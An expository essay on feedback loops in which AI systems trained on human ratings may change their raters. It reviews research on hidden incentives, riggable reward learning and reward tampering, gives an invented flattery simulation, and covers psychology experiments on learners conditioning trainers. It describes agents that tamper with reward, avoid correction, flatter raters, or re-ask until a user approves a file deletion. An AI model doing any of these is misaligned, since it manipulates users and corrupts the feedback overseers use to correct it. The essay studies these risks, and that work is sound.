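An objective can contain an influence incentive without the trained system ever responding to it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system's own behaviour causes in the data it receives. For example, a news recommender can change what its readers like, which changes the raters themselves, or drive some readers away, which only changes who does the rating. Either can make later clicks easier to predict.

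Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner acts as though it did not exist, and revealed if the learner would pursue it given enough capacity and training. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because the behaviour is too hard to learn, so this failure alone does not show that the incentive is hidden. To reduce that ambiguity, the researchers built two tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any revealed incentive.

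In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and is penalized by the square of each error. The intended prediction is therefore zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss in the current round. The learner fails the test if it accepts this added loss to make its future predictions easier.

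The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Steady cooperation therefore earns 0 per round and steady defection earns −0.5. The learner's objective counts only the current round, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure in this test, though it is normally the admirable choice, because the learner is giving up reward now to improve its later circumstances. A system that gave up a little reward now to make its raters easier to please would be doing the same.

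Ordinary learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues also tested population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was still trained to maximize only immediate reward. But learners that had happened to cooperate earned more reward later, so they ranked higher at selection and were copied more often. Failures became common in large populations, especially when selection was frequent.

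A simple learner sometimes failed even without a population. In three of five runs of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. When it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it came to associate cooperation with good results that its earlier move had produced. The same error could reinforce flattery in a model trained on ratings. If the model's earlier flattery has made its raters more lenient, its current flattery will score well, and training will attribute the score to the current answer.

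Population-based training also resembles a common way of developing products, in which a company tries several versions of a chatbot on users for a few weeks and keeps the most popular one. This favors versions that change users over those weeks in ways that make the version more popular, even if each version was trained to optimize only one reply at a time.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. With ten learners and ten copies, any later benefit from a learner's actions in one copy goes to another learner. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

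Context swapping did not work in a third, richer simulation, of a news recommender. Showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and they came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that the problem may not appear in weak systems. The researchers built drift into the simulation, so its presence there is not evidence that real readers' interests drift. They found that changing the training method increased the drift even though the performance measure stayed the same.

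Context swapping may have failed because all the recommenders pushed users in similar directions, so each one received users whom the others had already made easier to predict. Rotating raters among several chatbots would have the same weakness if all the chatbots flattered the raters.

### Systems that learn their goal from people

The models described so far treat a person's changing judgement as the thing to maximise. In another group of models, the agent does not know what its goal should be and has to find out from people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when such an agent learns about its goal while pursuing it.

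In the running example used by Armstrong and colleagues, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is worth 10 by the banker's reward function, and medicine is worth 1 by the doctor's. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". By choosing whom to ask, the child chooses its own goal, so it asks the mother and gets 10. The researchers call a learning process like this riggable, because the agent's actions change what it should expect to learn. The child would ask the mother even if doing so subtracted 1 point under both reward functions, for a total of 9, although asking the father would be better by both.

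If the parents always agree, the child cannot influence the answer, and asking only reveals a fact. In an intermediate case, each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, so the choice of whom to ask has no effect on average but can change the answer in a particular family. A reader of a post by Armstrong described the distinction in statistical terms. A process is unriggable if the agent's choices have no average effect on the goal it learns, and uninfluenceable if they have no effect in any individual case. Being unriggable is the weaker protection, and Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent can still exploit a process that is unriggable but not uninfluenceable.

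They also trained simple agents on a small grid where the agent could ask a parent which career was right or go straight to a reward. An agent that had not asked treated banker and doctor as equally likely to be right. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned never to ask and went straight to the banker reward, because a 50% chance of 10 was worth more to it than a certain 1. Judged by the parents' answer, its total reward was slightly below zero.

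Neither parent changes their mind in this example, so rigging is broader than changing raters' minds. It also includes steering towards people who will give a convenient answer, or away from questions whose answers would be inconvenient. A chatbot that drives off users who dislike flattery has rigged its feedback in this sense without changing anyone's taste.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "feedback tampering" for an agent's influence on how people train or update its reward function. In its example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function mistakenly favours rocks at first. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the value of rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard agent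 sets both to +1 and collects everything.

In one solution that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent judges all its plans by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by switching the values. Whether it accepts correction then depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it plans as though its present goal would govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. An agent of the second kind would leave Bob alone in his natural state, but it would keep feeding him theories if something else had already converted him.

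Another solution treats feedback as evidence about what people really want. Tampered feedback is then useless to the agent, just as a thermometer held over a candle is useless for measuring the temperature of a room. But the designer has to specify how people's feedback relates to their wishes, and the agent cannot check this from its data. Designers usually assume that people act more or less rationally towards their goals, which poorly describes feedback that the agent has already distorted. The approach also assumes that a person has a fixed set of wishes behind the feedback, which Carroll and colleagues doubt.

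Both groups of researchers also consider a counterfactual solution. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to pursue the goal that people would have written down an hour later if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still interfere with what they actually write, but gains nothing by it. For the woman with the short stories, this would mean training the assistant on the ratings she would have given if she had never used it. Nobody can observe those ratings, so the developer would have to estimate them, perhaps from similar people who haven't used the assistant.

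The guarantees are also narrower than they sound. Everitt and colleagues derive theirs from causal diagrams, in which an agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path leads from its actions through that thing to its reward. Such a path does not prove that the incentive exists. Their results also assume that the reward function does not itself affect the rest of the world. A person's judgement does, since someone who has come to enjoy praise will ask different questions and bring different work. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process which people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and repeated rounds of RLHF are close to such a process.

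### A simulation with invented numbers

None of these models directly compares exploited bias with rater change, but a small simulation can. All its numbers are invented. A chatbot gives honest answers and flattering ones, and the flattering share starts at $p = 0.10$. Raters approve of honest answers with probability 0.60 and of flattering ones with probability $q = 0.65$. In each round of training,

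$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\cdot\frac{q_t}{0.60} \qquad\text{and}\qquad q_{t+1} = q_t + \alpha\, p_t\,(0.9 - q_t)$$

The first equation makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its approval. The second makes raters like flattery more as they see more of it, up to a ceiling of 0.9. $\alpha$ sets how quickly their preferences change. If $\alpha = 0$, their preferences stay fixed, and training only exploits the bias they started with.

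| Round | Flattering share, $\alpha = 0$ | Overall approval, $\alpha = 0$ | Flattering share, $\alpha = 0.2$ | Approval of flattery, $\alpha = 0.2$ | Overall approval, $\alpha = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.605 | 10% | 0.65 | 0.605 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.607 | 15% | 0.68 | 0.612 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.610 | 27% | 0.72 | 0.632 |
| 15 | 27% | 0.613 | 51% | 0.77 | 0.688 |
| 20 | 36% | 0.618 | 81% | 0.84 | 0.792 |

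After five rounds, a developer could hardly tell the two runs apart. By round 20, the chatbot with changing raters flatters more than twice as often, and its approval rate has risen from 60.5% to about 79%. Most of that increase comes from the change in the raters, because the original raters would approve of only about 64% of the round-20 answers.

The amount of flattery, however, does not show whether the raters changed. It would also have reached 81% by round 20 if raters had approved of flattery with a constant probability of 0.72 from the beginning. The two cases differ in how approval of the same flattering answers changes over time. It stays at 0.72 with fixed raters and climbs from 0.65 to 0.84 with changing raters. The answers have to be the same ones because a chatbot that became better at flattery would produce a similar climb even if the raters stayed the same.

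The simulation also shows that a habit that scores worse at first can survive even if training gives no credit for later scores. Suppose raters initially dislike flattery slightly and approve of it with probability 0.55, with $\alpha = 0.2$. Its share falls to about 7% by round 10. But raters have been getting used to it, and by then they approve of it slightly more often than of honest answers. Its share then grows again, reaching 9% by round 20. The habit survives because training removes it more slowly than the raters adapt, and a stronger training step might have eliminated it first.

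Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse one part of this loop in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study how training amplifies a bias already in the preference data, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0$. In their analysis, sycophancy grows if the original model's answers that endorse a user's belief tend to earn a higher learned reward than its answers that don't. To a first approximation, it is enough to compare the average rewards of the two groups. In their computational experiments, reward gaps of this kind were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered.

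Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that keeps sycophancy from increasing, a penalty on agreement. If exposure to flattery changes the raters, the developer would have to keep measuring the gap in approval between flattering and honest answers and increasing the penalty. In the simulation this gap starts at 0.05. Even if a penalty held flattery at 10% of answers, 20 rounds of exposure with $\alpha = 0.2$ would raise approval of flattery to 0.73 and widen the gap to 0.13.

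*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* does let raters vary. It adds the rater's state $s$ at the time to the usual formula for choosing answer $y$ over answer $y'$:

$$p_s(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y \mid s) - r(x, y' \mid s)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is how much a rater in that state likes an answer, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability as before. The reward model learns an average over the states in which people did their rating, so it shifts if one kind of state becomes persistently more common. The paper presents this as a hypothesis about stressful working conditions, not about exposure to an AI system. To describe the loop between a chatbot and its raters, one would have to let the chatbot's own answers determine which states are common.

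The simulation also leaves out conditioning. Its raters come to like flattery through exposure alone, whatever they approved of. Adding conditioning would mean making the praise each rater receives depend on that rater's own approval. The simulation also keeps approval of honest answers at 0.60, whereas the woman with the short stories came to mark them down. If raters generally did the same, flattery would spread faster but overall approval would rise less, so a developer watching only the approval rate would have less warning. Most importantly, the result depends on $\alpha$, and only experiments on people can show whether $\alpha$ is 0.2, close to zero or negative, as it would be if people grew tired of flattery.

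## Experiments in which learners changed their human trainers

Psychologists studied how pupils, infants and conversation partners change the adults who teach, raise or interview them long before developers trained chatbots on ratings. Most of these experiments recorded what the adult did, such as praising, scolding or talking, but few recorded what the adult thought of the learner. They are therefore better evidence about whether a learner can condition its trainer's actions than about whether it can change the trainer's standards.

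Richard Herrnstein, an American psychologist, once set up a situation close to the rats' joke with two pigeons. According to *Shaping the Shaper*, by the consultancy Aubrey Daniels International, the birds were in adjoining boxes with a clear wall between them. The teacher pigeon had learned to peck a disc, and the pupil had to stand on a switch in the corner of its box. Both birds got food when the teacher pecked while the pupil stood on the switch. The teacher became more likely to peck when the pupil was in position, and its pecking rewarded the pupil for standing there. The apparatus fed the teacher, while the pupil's position signalled when a peck would produce food. Learners can also change their human teachers through signals, without rewarding them.

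### Pupils and teachers

In 1974, Sherman and Cormier published an experiment with one fifth-grade teacher and two disruptive pupils. Without the teacher's knowledge, they reduced first one pupil's disruption, then the other's. In this multiple-baseline design, if the teacher treats each pupil differently only after that pupil has changed, an event affecting the whole class is unlikely to be the cause. As the pupils improved, a larger share of the teacher's remarks to them responded to appropriate behaviour.

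The pupils had clearly influenced the teacher, but they had not conditioned her or him in the strict sense. The researchers' programme improved the pupils' behaviour on its own timetable, whatever the teacher said or did. Good behaviour was therefore not contingent on the teacher's remarks and could not reinforce them.

Craigie and Garcia (1978), in *Effects of Child Behavior Change on Teacher Verbal Behavior*, made this objection after running two similar experiments with six boys and their two teachers in fourth-grade classrooms. They also found a simpler explanation for most of the change in the teachers' remarks. Suppose a teacher comments on one in five of a boy's actions, good or bad. If the share of his actions that are appropriate rises from 50% to 80%, the share of comments about appropriate behaviour will rise from 50% to 80% too, although the teacher's habit hasn't changed. To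 detect a change in the teacher, one has to measure how often the teacher responds to an appropriate action when one occurs, which the share of all comments doesn't show. A chatbot's overall approval rate has the same defect, because it can rise when the answers change even if the raters don't.

Craigie and Garcia also had the teachers rate the boys every day, and the ratings improved moderately as the boys behaved better. Fair raters with fixed standards would also have given better ratings. The experiments included phases of placebo therapy, in which the boys received attention but no rewards for behaving better, to control for teachers seeing improvement because they expected it.

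*Improving Social Interactions Between Learning Disabled Adolescents and Teachers* (1981) illustrates why that precaution matters. Gorney-Krupsaw, Atwater and colleagues taught six boys at a junior high school in Kansas to start friendly exchanges, respond to requests and ask for individual help. The boys learned these skills in training but used them inconsistently in class. Their teachers nevertheless rated their classroom behaviour as more appropriate. The teachers had signed consent forms describing the project, so their expectations may explain some of the improvement. Observers found fewer negative exchanges and more neutral ones, but the teachers gave the boys no more positive attention than before, even though their ratings had risen.

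In another experiment from the 1970s, researchers trained a student to use approval on four teachers. As the student showed more approval and less disapproval, three of the teachers became more approving and all four became less disapproving. Most of these changes were still present six weeks later. This comes closer to a learner deliberately conditioning its teachers, but people also tend to be nicer to anyone who is nice to them. Separating these explanations would require a student who was equally friendly at moments unrelated to the teachers' behavior.

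The clearest contingency between a trainer's choice and a learner's success comes from a laboratory game. Arenson and Bialor (1976), in *Effects of Sex of Teacher and Schedule of Child's Correct Responses*, asked 25 female and 15 male college students to teach a simulated child to drop marbles through the correct one of four tubes. The students could use marbles of two colours as rewards. Whenever a student used the "correct" colour, the child answered correctly on the next trial. Arenson and Bialor counted a student as conditioned after ten correct marbles in a row.

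Ten of 15 women and four of 15 men reached that point within 100 trials. Someone choosing between two colours at random would do so only about 4% of the time, so most of the 14 who did had learned something. The difference between women and men is less certain, because with groups this small, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in fifteen experiments.

Another ten women received a correct answer after only half of their correct choices. The two who reached the criterion kept using the correct marble for longer after the rewards stopped. Intermittent schedules usually have this effect, although two people are very weak evidence for it.

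In the game, unlike in the classroom experiments, the learner's response rewarded a particular choice by the teacher. But the students were trying to make the child succeed, and they may simply have worked out which marble led to success. There is also no sign that they changed their view of what counts as a correct answer.

### Infants and parents

Infants are a useful test because nobody thinks they plan to train their mothers. Jacob Gewirtz, an American developmental psychologist, assumed that a mother and her infant reinforce each other's behaviour at the same time. In the 1970s, he and a colleague tested this in contrived exchanges, using an infant's head turns to condition the mother's facial expressions and an infant's sounds to condition her speech. Gewirtz's later *Conditioning paradigms and their interactions in maternal-infant interchange* gives another example, in which tickling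 makes the infant laugh and the laughter can reinforce the mother's tickling.

*Two-way direction of influence in mother-infant interaction* (LaRocca, 2001) used the same approach with five mothers and their infants. When a mother gave a chosen verbal response to a cue from her infant, the infant turned towards her image and made eye contact. Mothers gave the response more often when this attention followed it. In a reversal phase, the attention followed an alternative response, and the original one became less frequent. Meanwhile, the mothers' speech reinforced the infants' vocal sounds, so mothers and infants conditioned each other.

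None of the five mothers reported noticing the changes in her own speech or their connection with the infant's attention. The reversal makes a general increase in friendliness an unlikely explanation. This is stronger evidence for conditioning than the classroom studies provide, although the sample is tiny. The infant's attention changed how often the mother said something, but we do not know whether it changed her opinion of the infant or of what she had said.

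A child can also influence a parent by giving information. In *Mothers' Speech to Children Learning Language*, Snow (1972) found that mothers spoke more simply and repetitively to two-year-olds than to ten-year-olds. They adjusted their speech less when they could not see how the child responded. A blank look may have shown the mother that the child had not understood, without reinforcing anything. Similarly, a user who asks a chatbot shorter questions after several confused replies may be adapting sensibly to its limits.

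Parents can also give in because doing so brings relief, as the father of the whining boy did. Gerald Patterson, an American psychologist who studied aggressive children, called such exchanges coercive. The exchanges can get worse because each side reinforces the other. A parent who holds out against moderate screaming but gives in when it becomes unbearable rewards only the loudest screams.

In Patterson's account, a parent may deplore screaming and still give in to it sooner every week. The same pattern would be enough to corrupt human feedback used for training if giving in meant pressing a button marked "approve". For example, a coding agent might ask for permission to delete some files, be refused, and ask again in slightly different words until the user agrees. Because agreeing stops the requests, the user could become more likely to agree next time without thinking any better of the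 deletion.

Solman, Vollmer and colleagues (2005), in *Descriptive Analyses of Caregiver Reprimands*, suggest that negative reinforcement may also keep caregivers reprimanding, because problem behaviour drops briefly after a reprimand and the caregiver gets relief. Observing ordinary exchanges cannot settle this, because a caregiver may reprimand just as the misbehaviour was about to end anyway. If the suggestion is right, a caregiver could go on reprimanding for months without improving the child's behaviour, since each reprimand would seem to work briefly.

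### Small signs of agreement

Praise from a chatbot more closely resembles a listener's signs of agreement. In 1955, the American psychologist Joel Greenspoon reported that people asked to say whatever words came to mind said more plural nouns when the experimenter murmured "mmm-hmm" after each one. In the same year, William Verplanck, another American psychologist, reported testing the effect of agreement in ordinary conversation. For ten minutes, student experimenters counted how often their partners stated an opinion. For the next ten, they agreed with each opinion or paraphrased it, and then they stopped responding this way. All 24 partners stated opinions more often while the experimenter was agreeing or paraphrasing, and 21 did so less often afterwards.

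There are good reasons to doubt this result. When Nathan Azrin and colleagues repeated the conversation experiment in 1961, their student experimenters obtained the same effect, but students led to expect the opposite effect obtained that instead. It then emerged that students had departed from the procedure and even invented data. If the result is sound, a chatbot that agrees with every opinion could make its user more opinionated within minutes.

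*The Operant Conditioning of Human Motor Behavior*, Verplanck's guide for student experimenters, describes a laboratory class that also had trouble reproducing Greenspoon's effect. A few students succeeded with some of their subjects, but most failed with all of them. The successful students seemed to be the best-looking, most mature and most socially accepted members of the class. Verplanck inferred from casual observation that a murmur works only if the subject cares what the experimenter thinks.

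Experimenters solved the problem by making subjects respond to the reinforcer. They told subjects to work for points, tapped a pencil on the table to award each point, and had them write it down immediately. Failures then became much less common. Students could condition people to touch their chins, fold their hands or name authors, sometimes after a single reward. They could also choose the topic of a conversation by rewarding any sentence that contained the right kind of word.

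In one case, the experimenter rewarded mentions of the subject's immediate family, and the subject talked about them more and more. The rewards stopped working once the subject noticed that they were steering the conversation. The subject abruptly objected that the family was none of the experimenter's business, fell silent and changed the topic. Inquiries later revealed that this person had been worried about an alcoholic brother.

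This success also raised a problem for the theory, because someone told to earn points has a reason to work out how. Critics argued that Greenspoon's subjects had a similar puzzle to solve, though a less explicit one, and that they noticed which words pleased the experimenter and decided to cooperate. William Brewer, an American psychologist, reviewed the research in 1974 and concluded that there was no convincing evidence for operant or classical conditioning in adult humans. In his view, apparent conditioning depends on people working out the rule and choosing to act on it. He could point to experiments in which people changed their responses as soon as they were told that the rule had changed, before they had experienced any new consequences.

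A common reply is that people may notice the rule only after their behaviour has changed. In one record in Verplanck's guide, a person learned to fold their hands for points and put the rule into words only after reaching the maximum rate. Other subjects responded at a steady rate after one reward and could not necessarily say what earned them points.

However, someone can fail to state the experimenter's rule and still be following a different rule that happens to work. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Don Dulany pointed out that a subject might guess that the experimenter liked words from one category and therefore list "rubies, emeralds, pearls". The guess is wrong, but it produces plural nouns. A researcher who asks only about plurals would count the subject as unaware.

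Some experiments try to avoid the difficulty by rewarding responses that people cannot observe in themselves. In 1959, Ralph Hefferline and colleagues played music to people through headphones and interrupted it with noise. A thumb twitch too small to see or feel switched the noise off. The twitches became more frequent, though the participants did not know they were making them. In "double agent" experiments around 1970, Howard Rosenfeld and Donald Baer instead distracted people from the possibility that anyone was conditioning them. Each participant believed they were the experimenter and tried to condition another person's behaviour, while that person's responses reinforced the participant's own choice of words. The participants did not notice, so this is the closest human equivalent of the joke about the rats.

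Researchers still disagree about whether people can be conditioned without awareness. In 2008, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues reported that people learned which choices paid from symbols shown too briefly to see. In 2021, Lina Skora and colleagues found no such learning when they checked more strictly that people had not seen the symbols, and concluded that instrumental conditioning in humans requires awareness. This result does not rule out the learning that Rosenfeld and Baer reported, because seeing a smile without noticing what it follows is different from not seeing a symbol. It would still be unsafe to assume that a chatbot can readily condition adults who don't know what its praise depends on.

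The loop doesn't depend on that assumption, though. The woman with the short stories may know that the assistant is nicer when she brings it a draft, and bring more drafts for that reason. She would, however, have to miss the effect on her ratings. Awareness matters more for detecting the loop. If raters change their behaviour only when they have at least a rough idea of what brings a pleasant response, a developer could learn a lot by asking them. If Rosenfeld and Baer were right, interviews would miss some cases.

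### People training virtual dogs and robots

The experiments on teachers and mothers did not use the adult's approval to train a machine. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) came much closer to doing so in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They recruited people online to teach a virtual dog to cross a grid as quickly as possible without stepping on green cells. After every step, the trainer rated the dog on a slider from −50, representing punishment including a mild electric shock, to +50, representing praise and treats.

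The researchers told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright one took a detour around them, and a good one took the shortest permitted route. For two rounds, the dog behaved according to its description. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers then compared how trainers rated the dog's first step in that round, which was identical in all three groups.

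| The dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the same step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

All the trainers judged the same step, and only the dog's history differed. Trainers of the formerly bad dog tended to praise the step, while the others tended to criticise it. The bad dog's average rating differed from those of the alright and good dogs, which did not differ reliably from each other.

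Conditioning cannot explain the result, since the researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance and no rating could change it. The trainers' standards do not seem to have changed either. They probably all still thought the shortest route was best, as the instructions implied. Someone who wants to teach has good reason to praise a poor solution when it is an improvement and criticise the same solution later, as trainers deliberately do in shaping.

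MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback is close to what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total from following the policy throughout. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour. Suppose crossing the green cells is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +6 for a dog that usually crosses the green cells and −4 for one that usually takes the shortest route.

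The advantage is zero for the alright dog, which already takes the detour, yet its trainers gave it the lowest average rating. They may have been comparing the dog with the goal as well as with its past, or they may have been getting impatient because it had made no progress. The formula describes the direction of the main effect well, but it does not fully account for how people gave feedback.

An action's advantage is how much better it is than the learner's usual behaviour. If feedback reflects advantage, praise should fade as the learner comes to choose a good action almost every time, because that action becomes its usual behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which trainers gave less feedback over time, and researchers who trained an agent in an online chat room reported difficulties because of the same decline. Trainers might also have responded less because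 they were tired, so the virtual dog experiment looked at whether people praised or criticised a step rather than how often they responded.

Fading praise can make a learner worse if its designers assume that feedback has a fixed meaning. TAMER, an earlier method for training agents with human feedback, learns to predict the feedback for each action and chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. In a demonstration, MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small robot to stay still when it could see a ball, giving it many rewards in quick succession. They then trained it to move forward when it could see only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward.

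The robot then moved forward. The trainer meant the single reward as "yes, carry on", but it was much smaller than the earlier burst, so the program lowered its prediction for staying still until the prediction for moving forward was higher. Under the researchers' own method, COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action it follows. The robot learned all five behaviours they tried with COACH, each in under two minutes. It learned only the three simpler ones with TAMER, even though the trainer in both cases was one of the researchers and knew how the methods worked.

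The opposite problem arises when a program treats feedback as a reward to collect. If a trainer praises a robot for returning to a path more strongly than they scold it for leaving, the robot can earn more reward by repeatedly leaving and returning than by staying on the path. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which such cycles of positive reward led to unintended behaviour. The trainer doesn't have to change for this to happen, since the system exploits a way of giving feedback that would work well with a dog or a child.

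In a TAMER experiment published in 2012, Bradley Knox and colleagues made the agent respond to the trainer's behaviour. When a trainer gave feedback less often, the agent began choosing actions that it predicted were worse, which led trainers to give more feedback. The end of the bad behaviour could have negatively reinforced giving feedback, much as a child's silence reinforces a parent for giving in. But bad actions also give a trainer more to correct. For the extra feedback to count as conditioning, it would have to exceed what trainers give an agent that behaves badly just as often regardless of what they do.

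### From these trainers to people who rate AI

According to Verplanck's guide, a reinforcer should above all begin abruptly, follow the response as soon as possible, and never come without it. Arenson and Bialor's simulated child and LaRocca's infants met these conditions reasonably well. A chatbot's reply within a conversation can meet the first two, but it fails the third if the chatbot praises nearly everything. The experiments therefore fit the earlier conclusion that replies can reward users' habits, such as bringing in drafts, far more easily than a model release can reward a rating.

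Even in favourable conditions, not everyone was conditioned. In the marble game, 14 of the 30 students who got a correct answer after every correct choice reached the criterion, as did two of the ten on the intermittent schedule. A chatbot's praise is less consistently tied to what its user does, so fewer people might respond to it. But users may talk to a chatbot for months, whereas the students had at most 100 trials. Verplanck's observation about prestige suggests that the effect will also depend on how much a user cares about the chatbot's opinion. Someone who confides in it probably cares more than an annotator comparing answers about tax law.

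The virtual dog experiment applies more directly to ratings, but its effect would counteract the feedback loop that worries researchers. If people judge a chatbot against its own recent behaviour, flattery should earn less approval as it becomes normal. In the earlier simulation, that would make $\alpha$, the effect of exposure on approval, negative. Judging this way could still mislead a developer, because an update might earn high ratings for improving on a bad predecessor, then lower ratings a few months later for identical answers.

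When a developer collects thumbs-up ratings, raters have no stated point of comparison and can supply one from memory. When they choose between two answers instead, a general sense that the model has improved should raise their opinion of both about equally and leave the choice unchanged. Pairwise choices therefore offer some protection against this kind of drift, but not against a growing preference for warm answers over blunt ones, which would change which answer they choose.

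The people who trained the virtual dog knew they were teaching, and used praise and criticism to move it towards a goal. A user who leaves a heart on a reply as a goodbye isn't trying to teach. An annotator may know that the ratings train a model, but usually has instructions to judge the answers as they stand. Neither has as much reason as a dog trainer to reward improvement, so their ratings may be steadier, or may drift for other reasons.

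None of these experiments made the learner's response depend on the rater's approval and later tested the rater's judgement on the same material. LaRocca's experiment made the response depend on approval, but counted utterances instead of testing judgement. MacGlashan and colleagues had trainers judge a fixed action, but their dog ignored its trainer. Unlike algorithms trained to steer human choices, most of the learners also did not select their responses for their effect on the teacher.

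## Experiments in which AI changed people's choices, judgements and ratings

A machine learning system can be trained to select its responses for their effect on a person. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained an algorithm to steer people's choices by deciding when to reward those choices. The experiment is closer to operant conditioning than the later experiments with chatbots are, although nobody in it rated an AI's output.

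### An algorithm that learned when to reward people

In one of three games, a person chose between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice, a smiley face meant that the person had earned a cent, and a sad face meant that they had not. Before each choice, the algorithm decided which squares, if any, would pay. Its goal was to make the person choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't reward only the target.

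The researchers first trained a neural network to predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards, using data from 484 people who had played without an adversary. They then trained the algorithm by reinforcement learning against this network, which served as a simulated player, and gave the algorithm a point whenever the simulated player chose the target. The algorithm then played 157 new people. The network tracked what each person had experienced so far, and the algorithm used that record to place the next rewards.

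These people chose the target 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. Simulated games show that the algorithm often began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the player settled on the target, the algorithm assigned rewards to the other square, where the player was unlikely to find them. It also rewarded the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later, and did so more often for a while if the player strayed. For players who tended to go back to the target after trying the other square without success, the algorithm put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

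*Attractor Inversion*, a later analysis of such adversaries, fitted very small neural networks to people's choices to see which parts of their decision process changed. In the two-square game, only the networks' response to unrewarded choices shifted significantly. That fits a strategy of hiding rewards on the square the algorithm steers people away from.

In an invented example, a person chooses the target 70 times and collects 20 of its rewards, then chooses the other square 30 times and collects two. The target would have produced a reward 29% of the time and the other square 7%, so preferring the target would have been reasonable. The algorithm could steer people who were reasoning well, because it controlled which rewards they saw.

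This is operant conditioning by a trained system. But the experiment measured only people's choices while the algorithm was rewarding them, so it provides no evidence that their judgements changed.

The reward model usually used to train a chatbot has no record of what the rater has seen before, so it cannot represent a rater who is becoming easier to please. A policy trained against it therefore cannot learn that an answer today will raise ratings next month. Dezfouli and colleagues' simulated player, by contrast, represented how earlier rewards change later choices, and the algorithm received credit for every target choice in the game. Training a chatbot on long conversations with simulated users who change along the way could provide both conditions.

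The simulation would have to be accurate, though, because tactics that worked on one kind of learner worked much less well on another. The researchers trained a second version of the algorithm against a simulated player that used Q-learning. It got that player to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the network that imitated people to do so only 58% of the time. The original version got that network to choose the target 76% of the time, compared with 70% for real people.

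In the second game, people had to press a key for a common signal and hold back for a rare one. The algorithm could only rearrange the signals, without any information about the person playing. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The algorithm had placed more rare signals late in the game, when earlier players had made more mistakes. This resembles exploited bias, because the algorithm relied on a lapse in attention that would have happened anyway.

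In the third game, which was about trust, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could pass some of it to the algorithm. The experimenters tripled whatever the person passed on, and the algorithm decided how much to return. An algorithm trained to earn as much as possible made generous repayments at first, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It gave up money early because people invest more after a good repayment. This shows that a trained system can accept a short-term loss to make people more favourable later. The researchers trained another version to equalise the two sides' earnings, and it narrowed the gap. The same method can therefore steer people towards a fair result or an exploitative one, depending on the objective.

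### People who absorb an AI's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured judgement more directly, in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and decided whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

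The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. Noise in the answers explains much of this increase. When the researchers trained the classifier on correct labels with 3% switched towards "sad", it reproduced the 3% bias. When they used random labels with the same 3% bias, it called every set sad. If a classifier cannot find any pattern in the labels, its most accurate strategy is to always give the more common answer. Training on noisy human ratings could exaggerate a slight preference for praise in the same way, even if the raters themselves did not change.

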